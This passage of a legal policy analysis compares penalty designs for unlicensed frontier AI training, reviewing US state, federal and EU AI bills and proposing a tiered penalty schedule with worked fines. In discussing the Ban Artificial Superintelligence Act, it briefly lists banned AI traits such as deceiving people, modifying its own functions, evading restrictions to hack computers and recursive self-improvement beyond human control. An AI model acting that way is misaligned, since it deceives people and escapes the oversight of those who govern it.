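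There is also some evidence of unequal treatment. In a 2003 article, Firestone analyzed a random sample of 325 pollution cases from 1990 to 1997. He found that the EPA mostly seemed to choose between administrative, civil and criminal action to reduce harm, with little sign of political motives. But he was concerned that it seemed more likely to take criminal action against small companies than against Fortune 500 companies.

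Enforcement can also change sharply while the law stays the same. The Justice Department filed only 16 civil complaints for the EPA in 2025, 76% fewer than in the first year of the Biden administration, according to Reuters' *US environmental enforcement by Trump’s EPA drops to record low* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project, the watchdog group behind that count, found no increase in administrative cases to make up for the drop (*Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term*). Staff losses may explain part of the drop. According to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*, at least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year, and in December 2025 the EPA adopted a policy of working with suspected violators before taking formal action. The EPA (2026),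 however, called its enforcement and compliance results the strongest in years.

Defenders of graded offenses reply that the tiers limit prosecutors' discretion. A prosecutor who can prove carelessness but has no evidence of knowledge cannot make the offense a felony, and a defendant who rejects the charge can go to trial, as Robert Kaluza did and won after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The tiers also give people notice of the penalties they risk. Congress cannot foresee every way of breaking a complicated law, and prosecutors have broad discretion over other economic crimes too.

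This reply is convincing about the harshest outcomes because the tiers cap the sentence for each offense. It is much less convincing about the mildest because prosecutors can still decline to bring a charge. The limits also depend on clear definitions. If "knowingly" covers a developer that honestly miscounted, as it might under *Weitzenhoff*, the prosecutor alone decides whether to charge the mistake as a felony. A training law could reduce this problem by defining knowledge precisely and requiring the regulator to publish its criteria for referring cases to prosecutors. It could also require the regulator to publish anonymous summaries of the cases it chose not to refer.

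### Applying the record to a few AI developers

Pollution law covers many thousands of sites, and most of the corporate defendants in Uhlmann's database were privately held. A training license, by contrast, might apply to only a dozen or so companies, several of them among the richest in the world. The average monetary penalty for individuals in the Ozymy and Ozymy study was about $33,000, which is a poor guide to what would deter an executive in charge of a $300 million training run. Ozymy and Ozymy also describe it as an open question whether criminal prosecution deters environmental crime at all.

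The most prominent prosecutions of very large companies, such as those over the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon spills, followed highly visible disasters. These prosecutions do not show whether prosecutors would charge a leading AI company over an unlicensed run that had harmed nobody. Such a case might affect national security and the wider economy, so senior officials would probably be involved in the decision to charge from the start.

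Even years of enforcement might reveal little. Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers for five years and finds no violations. If each developer has the same independent chance of a detectable violation each year, the highest annual rate that is still consistent with this record at 95% confidence is about 6%:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.06

At that rate, the regulator should expect to detect a violation about every 20 months. The clean record could therefore mean that the penalties worked, that no developer was tempted, that the regulator was lucky, or that it missed violations.

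Courts would also have few chances to interpret the law. Under the Clean Water Act, prosecutors brought about 95 negligence cases from 1987 to 1998 before an appeals court explicitly approved the ordinary negligence standard in *Hanousek*. If prosecutors charged one AI developer every few years, similar questions might remain open for decades unless Congress answered them in the statute.

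## How AI bills and laws have graded their penalties

Few AI bills or laws make the penalty depend on what the violator knew. California and New York enforce their frontier AI laws with civil fines alone. Three proposals would add prison terms, but they differ in the mental state that prosecutors would have to prove.

| Text | Conduct covered | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
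| S. 5616, criminal penalty | Deploying a model that the regulator has prohibited | Knowledge | 10 years in prison | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 5616, civil penalty | Any breach of the act | None | $1 million per day | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Deploying a model without taking part in federal testing | None | No maximum; at least $1 million per day | Introduced September 2025 |
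| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Building superintelligence or a system with listed warning signs; breaking the rules for advanced AI | Recklessness is enough for a crime | 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Introduced September 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | Training AI to act as a companion, among other things | Knowledge | 60 years in prison | Introduced December 2025 |
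| California SB 1047 | Breaking safety duties that begin before training | None | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a repeat | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or report; false statements; breaking one's own safety framework | None, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation | Enacted 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Failing to report; false statements | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Enacted 2025, later amended |
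| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Breaking the duties of model providers | Negligence or intention | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enacted 2024 |

### Civil fines with and without fault

Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before release if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would have had to fine anyone who failed to comply with any part of the act, regardless of what that person knew, but it could have set the fine at any amount up to $1 million a day. Unlike the Clean Water Act, the bill lists no factors for choosing the amount.

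S. 5616 controls release, but its civil fines could also apply to some conduct during training. Developers would have to protect their model weights and follow the office's standards for reducing risks while they train a model. However, the bill covers a model only if it is "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could argue that an unfinished model, which nobody outside the company can use, falls outside the bill. A law that licensed training would need to define covered models without that condition.

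The office would also have imposed the fines itself. The senators introduced the bill six months after the Supreme Court ruled in *Jarkesy* that some agency penalties require a jury, but the bill gives the accused no way to request one.

S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A violator would owe at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum daily fine under S. 5616. This minimum is a bad rule for honest mistakes. If a licensing law copied it, the careful developer in variant (a) of the running example would owe at least $60 million for 60 days, and neither a judge nor the regulator could go below that on the ground that a hidden software fault had caused the violation.

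State fines are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's law, fault matters only for false statements about a model's risks or the company's safety practices, which are not violations if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's legislature passed a bill with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

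Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider broke its duties intentionally or negligently. Under such a rule, the developer in variant (a) would owe nothing, while the one in variant (b), which never updated its estimate, could owe the full amount. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) contrasts US proposals with the AI Act's ceiling of €35 million or 7% of turnover. That ceiling applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. The ceiling for model providers that break their duties is lower.

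California's earlier bill, SB 1047, is the most useful precedent for setting the amount of a penalty. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training, developers had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, valued at average cloud prices, or up to 30% for a later violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

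The next table applies each formula to the running example, a 60-day, $300 million training run, assuming that the whole cost is for computing and that the run counts as one violation unless the fine is daily.

| Formula | Fine for a first violation | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 or New York | Up to $1 million | 0.3% |
| California SB 1047 | Up to $30 million | 10% |
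| S. 5616 | Up to $60 million | 20% |
| S. 2938 | At least $60 million | 20% or more |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $10 billion in turnover | Up to $300 million | 100% |

The state fines may be enough to make a company publish a report on time, but a developer could treat them as a trivial cost of unlicensed training. Turnover is a poor substitute for the cost of a run, since a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. The European formula would cap that startup's fine at €15 million. SB 1047's formula avoids this problem, although 10% would be low for a developer that broke the law deliberately.

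### A felony for defying the regulator

S. 5616 also creates one crime, knowingly deploying a model after the office has prohibited it, which carries up to ten years in prison. The bill sets no criminal fine, so a convicted company could be fined up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime, under the general federal statute on fines.

Several steps come before the crime. A developer that wanted to release a model would have to run the office's tests, submit the results and give written notice. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model, and could prohibit its release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The office would have to notify the developer within five days and explain its decision. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

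This procedure makes knowledge easy to prove. Releasing a model is normally lawful, so a court following *Rehaif* would probably require proof that the developer knew of the prohibition. Prosecutors could produce the office's letter, and a developer that released the model after receiving that letter would almost certainly know that it was breaking the law. The offense is therefore close to a willful one in practice, even though the bill uses the word "knowingly".

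The weakness is that the office can prohibit a model only after reviewing it, and a review starts when the developer gives notice. A developer that never gave notice would face daily fines and perhaps a court order, but not prison. If a training law copied this structure, the executives in variants (c) to (f) would avoid the felony as long as they hid the run from the regulator. Even the one helping a hostile state would face a lighter penalty than a developer that applied honestly, was refused and trained anyway. A licensing law should make it a crime to train without approval, whether or not the regulator has refused approval.

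S. 5616 also defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a prohibited model for its own research without committing the crime.

The 2024 model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, came closer to a training license. As *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* summarizes it, the text combines permits with hardware monitoring and emergency powers, and includes civil and criminal liability for non-compliance or misuse. It would also sort AI systems into levels of risk, which determine which developers face the strictest rules. These levels do not grade violators by fault, since the developer of a very dangerous system may have made an honest mistake.

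### The Ban Act's prison terms

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would impose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI.

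Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins adds that the department head could change the threshold as the technology advanced.

The lower threshold would make one kind of honest mistake less likely. Even the outdated estimate in variant (b) was more than eight times 10^25, so the executive would have known from it that she needed permission. But many more developers would be near the threshold, including some without a legal department.

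Sanders and Casar's bill would punish both attempted and completed violations, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the 20-year maximum would apply only "in some cases". Wilkins reports that individuals could also face ten-year bans from working in the industry.

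The bill's most important feature for a penalty scale is the mental state it requires. Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason in November 2026 that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. None of the three model statutes imposes a long sentence for recklessness.

Suppose engineers tell an executive that a training run has a 30% chance of producing a system the law forbids, and she lets it start. A 30% chance is too low to be the "high probability" that the Model Penal Code treats as knowledge, but she has consciously taken a substantial risk, so a jury could find her reckless. If the 20-year maximum applies to reckless violations, she could receive the same sentence as someone who set out to build the forbidden system.

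There is a good argument for using recklessness as the standard in this bill. Nobody can know before training exactly what a model will be able to do, so a ban that required knowledge would rarely apply until the forbidden system already existed. It would also reward developers who avoided finding out. A license based on compute has less of this problem, because an executive can know how many operations she has planned. Recklessness therefore fits a ban on capabilities better than it fits a rule about the size of a run, although a reckless violation should still carry a shorter sentence than a deliberate one.

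Criminalizing attempts would not help much against reckless developers, because courts generally require intent for an attempt even when a lower mental state is enough for the completed crime. Prosecutors could stop someone who was buying chips to build superintelligence, but they would find it much harder to convict someone who was only reckless about whether a planned system might turn out to be superintelligent.

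### Dissolving a company

MeriTalk describes the "corporate death penalty" as the forced dissolution of the company. A very rich company can pay any of the fines discussed so far, and dissolution would solve that problem. It could also make directors supervise risky projects more closely, since shareholders would lose the whole business.

But while a court can return a fine after a successful appeal, it cannot easily restore a company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into Enron, its client. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and nearly all of its roughly 28,000 US employees had left by the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. The Court ruled that the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict the firm without finding that it knew it was doing wrong.

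Dissolving an AI developer because of a mistake about its mental state would be just as hard to undo. Dissolution would also punish employees and customers who had nothing to do with the violation, and the model weights might pass to whoever bought the company's assets. A licensing law that included this penalty should reserve it for willful violations that senior managers had approved. It should also delay dissolution until the company had used all its appeals, and require a court order to keep the model secure in the meantime. For most serious violations, losing the right to hold a training license would remove the company from frontier development without closing its other businesses.

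### The dispute over the Ban Act

Schlangen mainly criticizes the bill for punishing developers for what their systems might lead to rather than for harm they had done. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six of these. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

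One of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Schlangen notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, another capacity on the list. By the sponsors' account, the bill would therefore outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in the same way.

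Roll Call reports that the other listed characteristics include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A chatbot that bluffs in a card game can, in some sense, deceive people. The department might explain the terms in its rules, but a 20-year sentence should not depend on guesses about what those rules will cover.

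Ganglani makes a related objection to the definition of superintelligence, and argues that no current system meets it. The second point is doubtful, because Sanders and Casar's summary covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could make a serious case that the best current models already qualify. Stan describes a higher bar that requires a system to outperform people in most domains or tasks. Developers would need to know which test applied to judge whether a run was legal.

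The Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a mental-state requirement can make a vague law less objectionable, especially by ensuring that people have notice that their conduct is illegal. Recklessness provides less of this protection than willfulness, because a reckless developer might only have suspected that its model could qualify, while a willful one understood that the law applied to it.

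The ban on possession also means that a company could not comply just by stopping a run if tests on day 40 showed that the model had one of the listed characteristics. A law of this kind needs a short period in which a developer can report the discovery and delete the model, or hand it over, without committing a crime, because otherwise developers have a strong reason not to run the tests.

The sponsors argue that these dangers are too serious to leave to the companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described the bill's aim as stopping companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar said that no other industry sets its own rules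 based on its tolerance for risk. He also stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Cappelletti reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

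The sponsors make a reasonable case for acting before a disaster, which is also the purpose of a training license, but it does not address Schlangen's objection that developers need to know which systems are illegal. Clear rules matter even more if a single mistake could lead to a catastrophe, because a developer can obey a rule about operations, chips or required tests more reliably than one about characteristics that "could lead to" something else. The bill's charter system could supply such rules. Prosecutors could then reserve long sentences for people who knowingly worked without a charter or broke its terms.

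### Prison and shields in state bills

Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced, would set a long sentence without considering how ordinary the conduct is. The bill would make it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, and would apply the same penalty to training AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or to act as a companion. Every violation would be a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years.

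The word "knowingly" does little to narrow this offense. Developers of general-purpose chatbots know that their training makes the models conversational and that some users seek emotional support from the models. Such a developer might be guilty even if it did not want to create a companion. A knowledge requirement protects people only if the facts they must know distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary work. The bill also has no lesser crime for less harmful conduct, so any charge under it would carry a 15-year minimum sentence.

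The debate over California's SB 1047 shows how easily people misunderstand a criminal penalty for developers. Early versions of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which California can punish with up to four years in prison. Opponents warned that engineers might go to jail for failing to predict how someone would misuse a model. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He was right about the law, but he removed the perjury provision in August 2024, leaving no criminal penalties in the bill.

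The provision would have worked much like the Clean Water Act's felony for false statements. Its removal suggests that legislators may find even a narrow criminal tier hard to defend in a bill about new and uncertain technology. A licensing law could reduce the confusion by stating, next to the offense, that a good-faith estimate is not a crime.

Illinois, which has enacted its own frontier law, has also considered a bill that uses mental state to protect developers. As introduced, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its frontier model if the developer did not cause them "intentionally or recklessly" and publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by entering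 into certain agreements with a federal agency.

A developer would therefore keep the shield if it was careless but lose it if it was reckless. The shield affects compensation for victims, not penalties for breaking a licensing rule. But if a state shielded negligent developers from lawsuits and a federal law had no negligence tier, the executive in variant (b) would face little more than a civil fine, even if her company's model later injured people. Congress should consider what victims can recover under state law before it decides how heavily to rely on the negligence tier.

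### Plans after the November 2026 elections

Cappelletti reported in September that the Ban Act was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The November elections gave Democrats a majority in the next Congress. According to Wilkins, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on the first day. He adds that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is promoting the bill with Casar and Sanders, but that moderate Democrats may not support it.

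In an interview released on November 11, Casar also proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said that it might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Act. But Schlangen notes that the Ban Act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

A narrow bill would need a definition even more than a broad one, because the whole offense would depend on it. Programmers already use AI to write the software that trains new models, so a ban on any use of AI in AI research would criminalize most people in the field. A ban limited to systems that improve themselves without human approval would be easier to justify. Mental state would also be easier for a court to assess, because it could ask whether the person in charge knew that nobody was approving the changes.

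Any bill, including the Ban Act and S. 2938, will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors who reintroduce their bills will have a chance to rewrite the penalties.

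## A penalty schedule for unlicensed training, worked through with numbers

The schedule below is illustrative, and no legislature has proposed it. It combines tiers from the three model statutes with fines large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Each fine is a share of the training run's computing cost, which is $300 million in the running example.

### The schedule

| Tier | What the government must prove | Longest prison term | Largest fine on the company | Main model |
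|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Violation | The run exceeded the threshold without a license | None | 10% of computing cost, or 1% if the developer proves that it took reasonable care and promptly stopped and reported | Clean Water Act civil penalty |
| 2. Gross negligence | Tier 1, plus a gross departure from reasonable care about the size of the run | 1 year | 25% | Clean Water Act misdemeanor, narrowed |
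| 3. Knowledge of the facts | Tier 1, plus knowledge of the run's size and of the missing license | 3 years | 100% | Clean Water Act felony |
| 4. Knowledge of illegality | Tier 3, plus knowledge that the law forbids the run | 10 years | 200% | Atomic Energy Act |
| 4. Knowledge of danger | Tier 3, plus knowledge that the run or the model creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury | 15 years, or 20 with knowledge of illegality | 200% | Clean Water Act endangerment felony, redrafted |
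| 5. Hostile purpose | Knowledge of illegality, plus a hostile purpose | Life | 200%, plus forfeiture of the model and chips | Atomic Energy Act |

Tier 1 is a civil violation, and the other tiers are crimes that must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Tier 3 requires that the defendant knew the license was missing, as in *Wilson*, to protect an executive whose legal department wrongly tells her that it has arrived.

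Tier 5 covers a person who intends to injure the United States, or who intends or knows that the model will strengthen the armed forces or intelligence services of a country named in the law. This is narrower than the Atomic Energy Act, which covers help to any foreign nation. A drafter who still found life imprisonment too harsh could use the export statute's 20 years, but would then need to lower tier 4's maximum to keep a gap between the tiers.

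False statements and tampering would be a separate felony, because a person can lie in an application without ever starting a run.

### Why the fines depend on cost

The table applies existing and proposed formulas to the 60-day run. The inflation-adjusted amounts come from the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*.

| Formula | Calculation | Total | Share of the run's cost |
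|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act civil penalty, as written | 60 × $25,000 | $1.5 million | 0.5% |
| The same penalty, adjusted for inflation | 60 × $68,445 | $4,106,700 | 1.4% |
| Clean Water Act fine for a knowing violation | 60 × $50,000 | $3 million | 1% |
| Clean Air Act civil penalty, adjusted for inflation | 60 × $124,426 | $7,465,560 | 2.5% |
| Civil penalty in S. 5616 | 60 × $1 million | $60 million | 20% |
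| Export civil penalty, if the run counts as the transaction | 2 × $300 million | $600 million | 200% |

The Clean Water Act's civil penalty for a blameless violation is now larger than its daily fine for a knowing felony. Congress requires agencies to adjust civil penalties for inflation, but the criminal fine has not changed since 1987. A training law that set its penalties in dollars would need to index both to inflation.

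A fine of a few million dollars would do little to deter a deliberate violation. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of deterrence, what matters is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that training without a license lets a developer finish three months early, that the lead is worth $200 million, and that the regulator has a 50% chance of catching the developer. The fine would have to exceed:

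$200 million ÷ 0.5 = $400 million

Of the six formulas, only a fine of twice the cost of the run is large enough to deter. If the chance of detection were 25%, the fine would have to exceed $800 million, and even twice the cost of the run would be too small. Prison terms and the loss of a license would then have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

The law would also have to define the cost of a run. A developer that rents its chips has an invoice, but one that owns them could claim that it paid only for electricity. Valuing every run at market rental prices would treat both developers alike. In the example, 100,000 chips running for 60 days provide 144 million chip-hours, so $300 million corresponds to about $2.08 per chip-hour.

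### Days, runs and operations

A daily fine gives the developer a reason to stop, but also a reason to train faster. With 200,000 chips instead of 100,000, the developer could perform the same computation in 30 days and halve its maximum fine, while producing an equally dangerous model.

A flat fine per run has the opposite problem, because once the developer has started, it owes nothing more for continuing. It could also dispute whether a run it paused and restarted counts as one run or two.

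Counting operations would follow the Clean Water Act's civil penalty for oil spills, which can depend on the number of barrels. The maximum is now $2,364 per barrel, or $7,093 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. The difference was important after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when a judge found that BP had been grossly negligent and that about 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf. At the rates in force in 2010, this finding raised the maximum from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion:

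3.19 million × $1,100 ≈ $3.5 billion

3.19 million × $4,300 ≈ $13.7 billion

BP later settled the civil penalty for $5.5 billion, more than the maximum without gross negligence.

A fine per operation would work much like a fine based on cost, but only at today's prices. The example run costs $1.5 million per 10^24 operations. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $30 million, and a 10% fine would fall from $30 million to $3 million, even though the model would be no safer. A fine per operation would not shrink, but Congress would have to set the rate without knowing what future runs will cost or how dangerous they will be.

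The schedule bases fines on the cost of the training run because a longer run costs more, however many chips the developer uses. In the example, that cost grows by $5 million a day. To deal with falling prices, the law could copy the export statute and set each maximum fine at a share of the cost or a fixed amount, whichever is greater.

For prison terms, the schedule treats the whole run as one offense, so sentences don't add up for each day of training. Continuing the run after the regulator orders a stop could count as a new offense. The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to serve a copy of this kind of order on the appropriate corporate officers. Doing the same for training runs would help prove that the officers knew the run was illegal.

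A single fault could affect several runs. The U.S. Code deals with a similar problem in water pollution by counting a "single operational upset" as one violation when it pushes several pollutants over their limits at the same time. A training law could likewise treat three runs as one violation if the same hidden software fault caused all three to exceed the threshold.

### Illegality and danger as separate factors

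An executive can know that a run is illegal without knowing that it is dangerous, as in variant (d), or know that it is dangerous without knowing that it is illegal. For example, the executive in variant (c), who has never heard of the license, might read on day 40 that the unfinished model can help make a dangerous virus, and let the run continue.

If the schedule used a single scale with endangerment above willfulness, prosecutors would have to prove that she knew the run was illegal before they could charge her with endangering people. They would probably fail, and she would face at most three years. The schedule therefore treats knowing that the run was illegal and knowing that it endangered people as separate aggravating factors. Either one raises the maximum for the knowing felony, as danger does in the Clean Water Act.

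Illegality and danger should be factors within one offense, not two separate crimes. Under *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), a court can generally punish someone for two crimes if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not. Separate crimes could therefore bring 10 years for illegality and 15 for danger, a total of 25 instead of the schedule's 20.

Congress could not leave these factors to the judge. *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) requires a jury to find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the maximum sentence. Jurors who found a knowing violation would then have to answer two more questions, one about the law and one about the danger.

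### Whether recklessness needs its own tier

The 30-day plan described earlier would stay just under the threshold if the chips ran at 35% of their top speed. Suppose engineers warn the executive of a 40% chance that the chips will run faster and the run will cross the threshold. She approves it without a license, and it crosses. She was reckless about the size of the run, but she did not know that it would exceed 10^26 operations.

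The schedule places her in tier 2, with a maximum of one year. This may seem lenient, since she deliberately took a chance, unlike an executive who forgot to repeat a calculation. A separate tier for recklessness, with a maximum of perhaps two years, would reflect the difference.

Jurors may not apply the distinction between reckless and knowing conduct reliably. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen, Morris Hoffman and colleagues asked ordinary people to assign punishments in scenarios that varied the offender's mental state. Participants had difficulty telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct. Adding a tier would not solve this, because jurors would still have to make that distinction. But without the extra tier, their choice matters more because the maximum penalty jumps from one year to three.

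Defining the size of a planned run by a fixed efficiency would avoid much of the problem. Suppose the law assumed that all chips run at 50% of their top speed. For the 30-day plan, which lasts 2,592,000 seconds, the calculation would be:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.3×10^26 operations

The developer would then need a license before it started, whatever speed it expected. An executive who knew the number of chips and the length of the run would know everything that made the run subject to the law. The drawback is that some developers would need a license for runs that turned out to use fewer than 10^26 operations.

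Developers would also have to keep their plans up to date. The export statute treats a statement to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect. Anyone who has made one must report a material change immediately after receiving information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to it. If the developer in variant (b) had filed its original estimate under such a rule, it would have had to correct the estimate when it added chips.

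With these two rules, a separate tier for recklessness about size would probably add little.

### Fitting lesser charges inside greater ones

A federal jury can convict a defendant of a lesser crime that is necessarily included in the one charged. In *Schmuck v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court held that every element of the lesser crime must also be an element of the crime charged.

The upper tiers of the schedule pass this test. A charge of hostile purpose includes a willful violation, which includes a knowing one. Jurors who doubted that an executive meant to help a hostile state could still convict her of knowingly breaking the law.

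Tier 2 needs more careful drafting. An executive who knew the exact size of a run did not estimate it carelessly, so her lawyers could argue that the knowing felony does not include gross negligence. She might then escape both charges if jurors thought she probably knew but were not certain. The law should state, as the Model Penal Code does, that proof of knowledge or recklessness also satisfies the negligence requirement.

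### The six variants

The next table shows the result for each variant if the whole 60-day run falls into one tier.

| Variant | Tier | Executive's longest prison term | Company's largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hidden software fault | 1, with reasonable care | None | $3 million |
| (b) Outdated estimate | 2 | 1 year | $75 million |
| (c) Knows the size but not the law | 3 | 3 years | $300 million |
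| (d) Knows that the run is illegal | 4 | 10 years | $600 million |
| (e) Also knows that it endangers people | 4, with both factors | 20 years | $600 million |
| (f) Wants to help a hostile state | 5 | Life | $600 million, plus forfeiture |

The outcome in variant (b) depends on how the jury judges the missing recount. If the jury finds only ordinary negligence, the executive has committed no crime, and the company owes a civil penalty of up to $30 million.

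Mental states can also change during a run. The schedule deals with this by applying each percentage only to the computing done while the developer was in that tier. Suppose that in variant (a) an engineer discovers the fault on day 40 and tells the executive, by which time the run has cost $200 million. If the company stops and reports the error, its maximum fine is $2 million:

1% × $200 million = $2 million

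If it continues to day 60, it loses the lower civil rate for the first 40 days and commits a knowing violation for the last 20:

(10% × $200 million) + (100% × $100 million) = $120 million

The decision to continue therefore exposes the company to another $118 million and the executive to prison. This gives the company a strong reason to stop once it knows about the fault, but a weaker reason to look for one, because a developer that never finds the fault would face at most $3 million if it could still prove reasonable care. Requiring independent checks of the measuring software would help.

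All these figures are maximums. A judge could impose much less, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

### Twice the gain or loss

Section 3571 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which allowed BP's large fine for the oil spill, would also affect these maximums. It sets default maximum fines for a felony of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, and it allows an alternative fine of up to twice the gross gain or loss. The maximum fine would be the highest of the applicable amounts under section 3571 and the training law.

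The default maximum fines do not increase with the seriousness of the felony, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* shows. If a training law graded only the prison terms, a company's default maximum fine would be $500,000 in tiers 3, 4 and 5, which is less than 0.2% of the cost of the run.

The gain could be far larger, but lawyers would argue about how to measure it. Suppose the company releases the model, spends $250 million operating it, and takes in $400 million in revenue before the regulator discovers the violation. The statute does not define "gross gain", so the maximum fine is $800 million if the term means revenue and $300 million if it means revenue minus operating costs. The company could also argue that it would have earned most of the money anyway, a few months later, if it had applied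 for a license.

If the regulator caught the run before release, the gain might be only the money the company saved by skipping the application and safeguards. If it saved $5 million, the fine could be $10 million. The loss formula could raise the fine only if the violation had cost someone else money, for example because a thief had used the model to steal from a bank.

A judge may decline to use the formula if it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. A 2008 edition of the Justice Department's manual for tax prosecutors warned them to consider *Apprendi* before relying on the formula, a concern that *Southern Union* later confirmed. Under the schedule, the jury would need to find only what the computing cost. The formula would remain available when twice the gain or loss was larger, because it applies unless Congress expressly excludes it.

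Judges must also consider whether the defendant can pass the cost of a fine on to consumers and whether a company has disciplined the employees responsible. A company may not pay an executive's fine unless the court finds that state law expressly permits it. This restriction may make personal fines a stronger deterrent, although $250,000 is still a small sum for many executives at frontier developers.

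### What the sentencing guidelines would add

The statute sets the maximum sentence, but federal judges start with guidelines from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The judge assigns the crime an offense level and adjusts it for the circumstances. A table then gives a range of months based on the adjusted level and the defendant's criminal record. The guidelines have been advisory since *United States v. Booker* (2005), so a judge can go above or below the range, but not above the statutory maximum.

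The table uses offense levels from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) and shows the ranges for a first offender before any reduction for pleading guilty.

| Crime | Offense level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly discharging an ordinary pollutant without a permit | 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 | 21–27 months |
| Evading export controls in general | 14 | 15–21 months |
| Evading national security export controls | 26 | 63–78 months |
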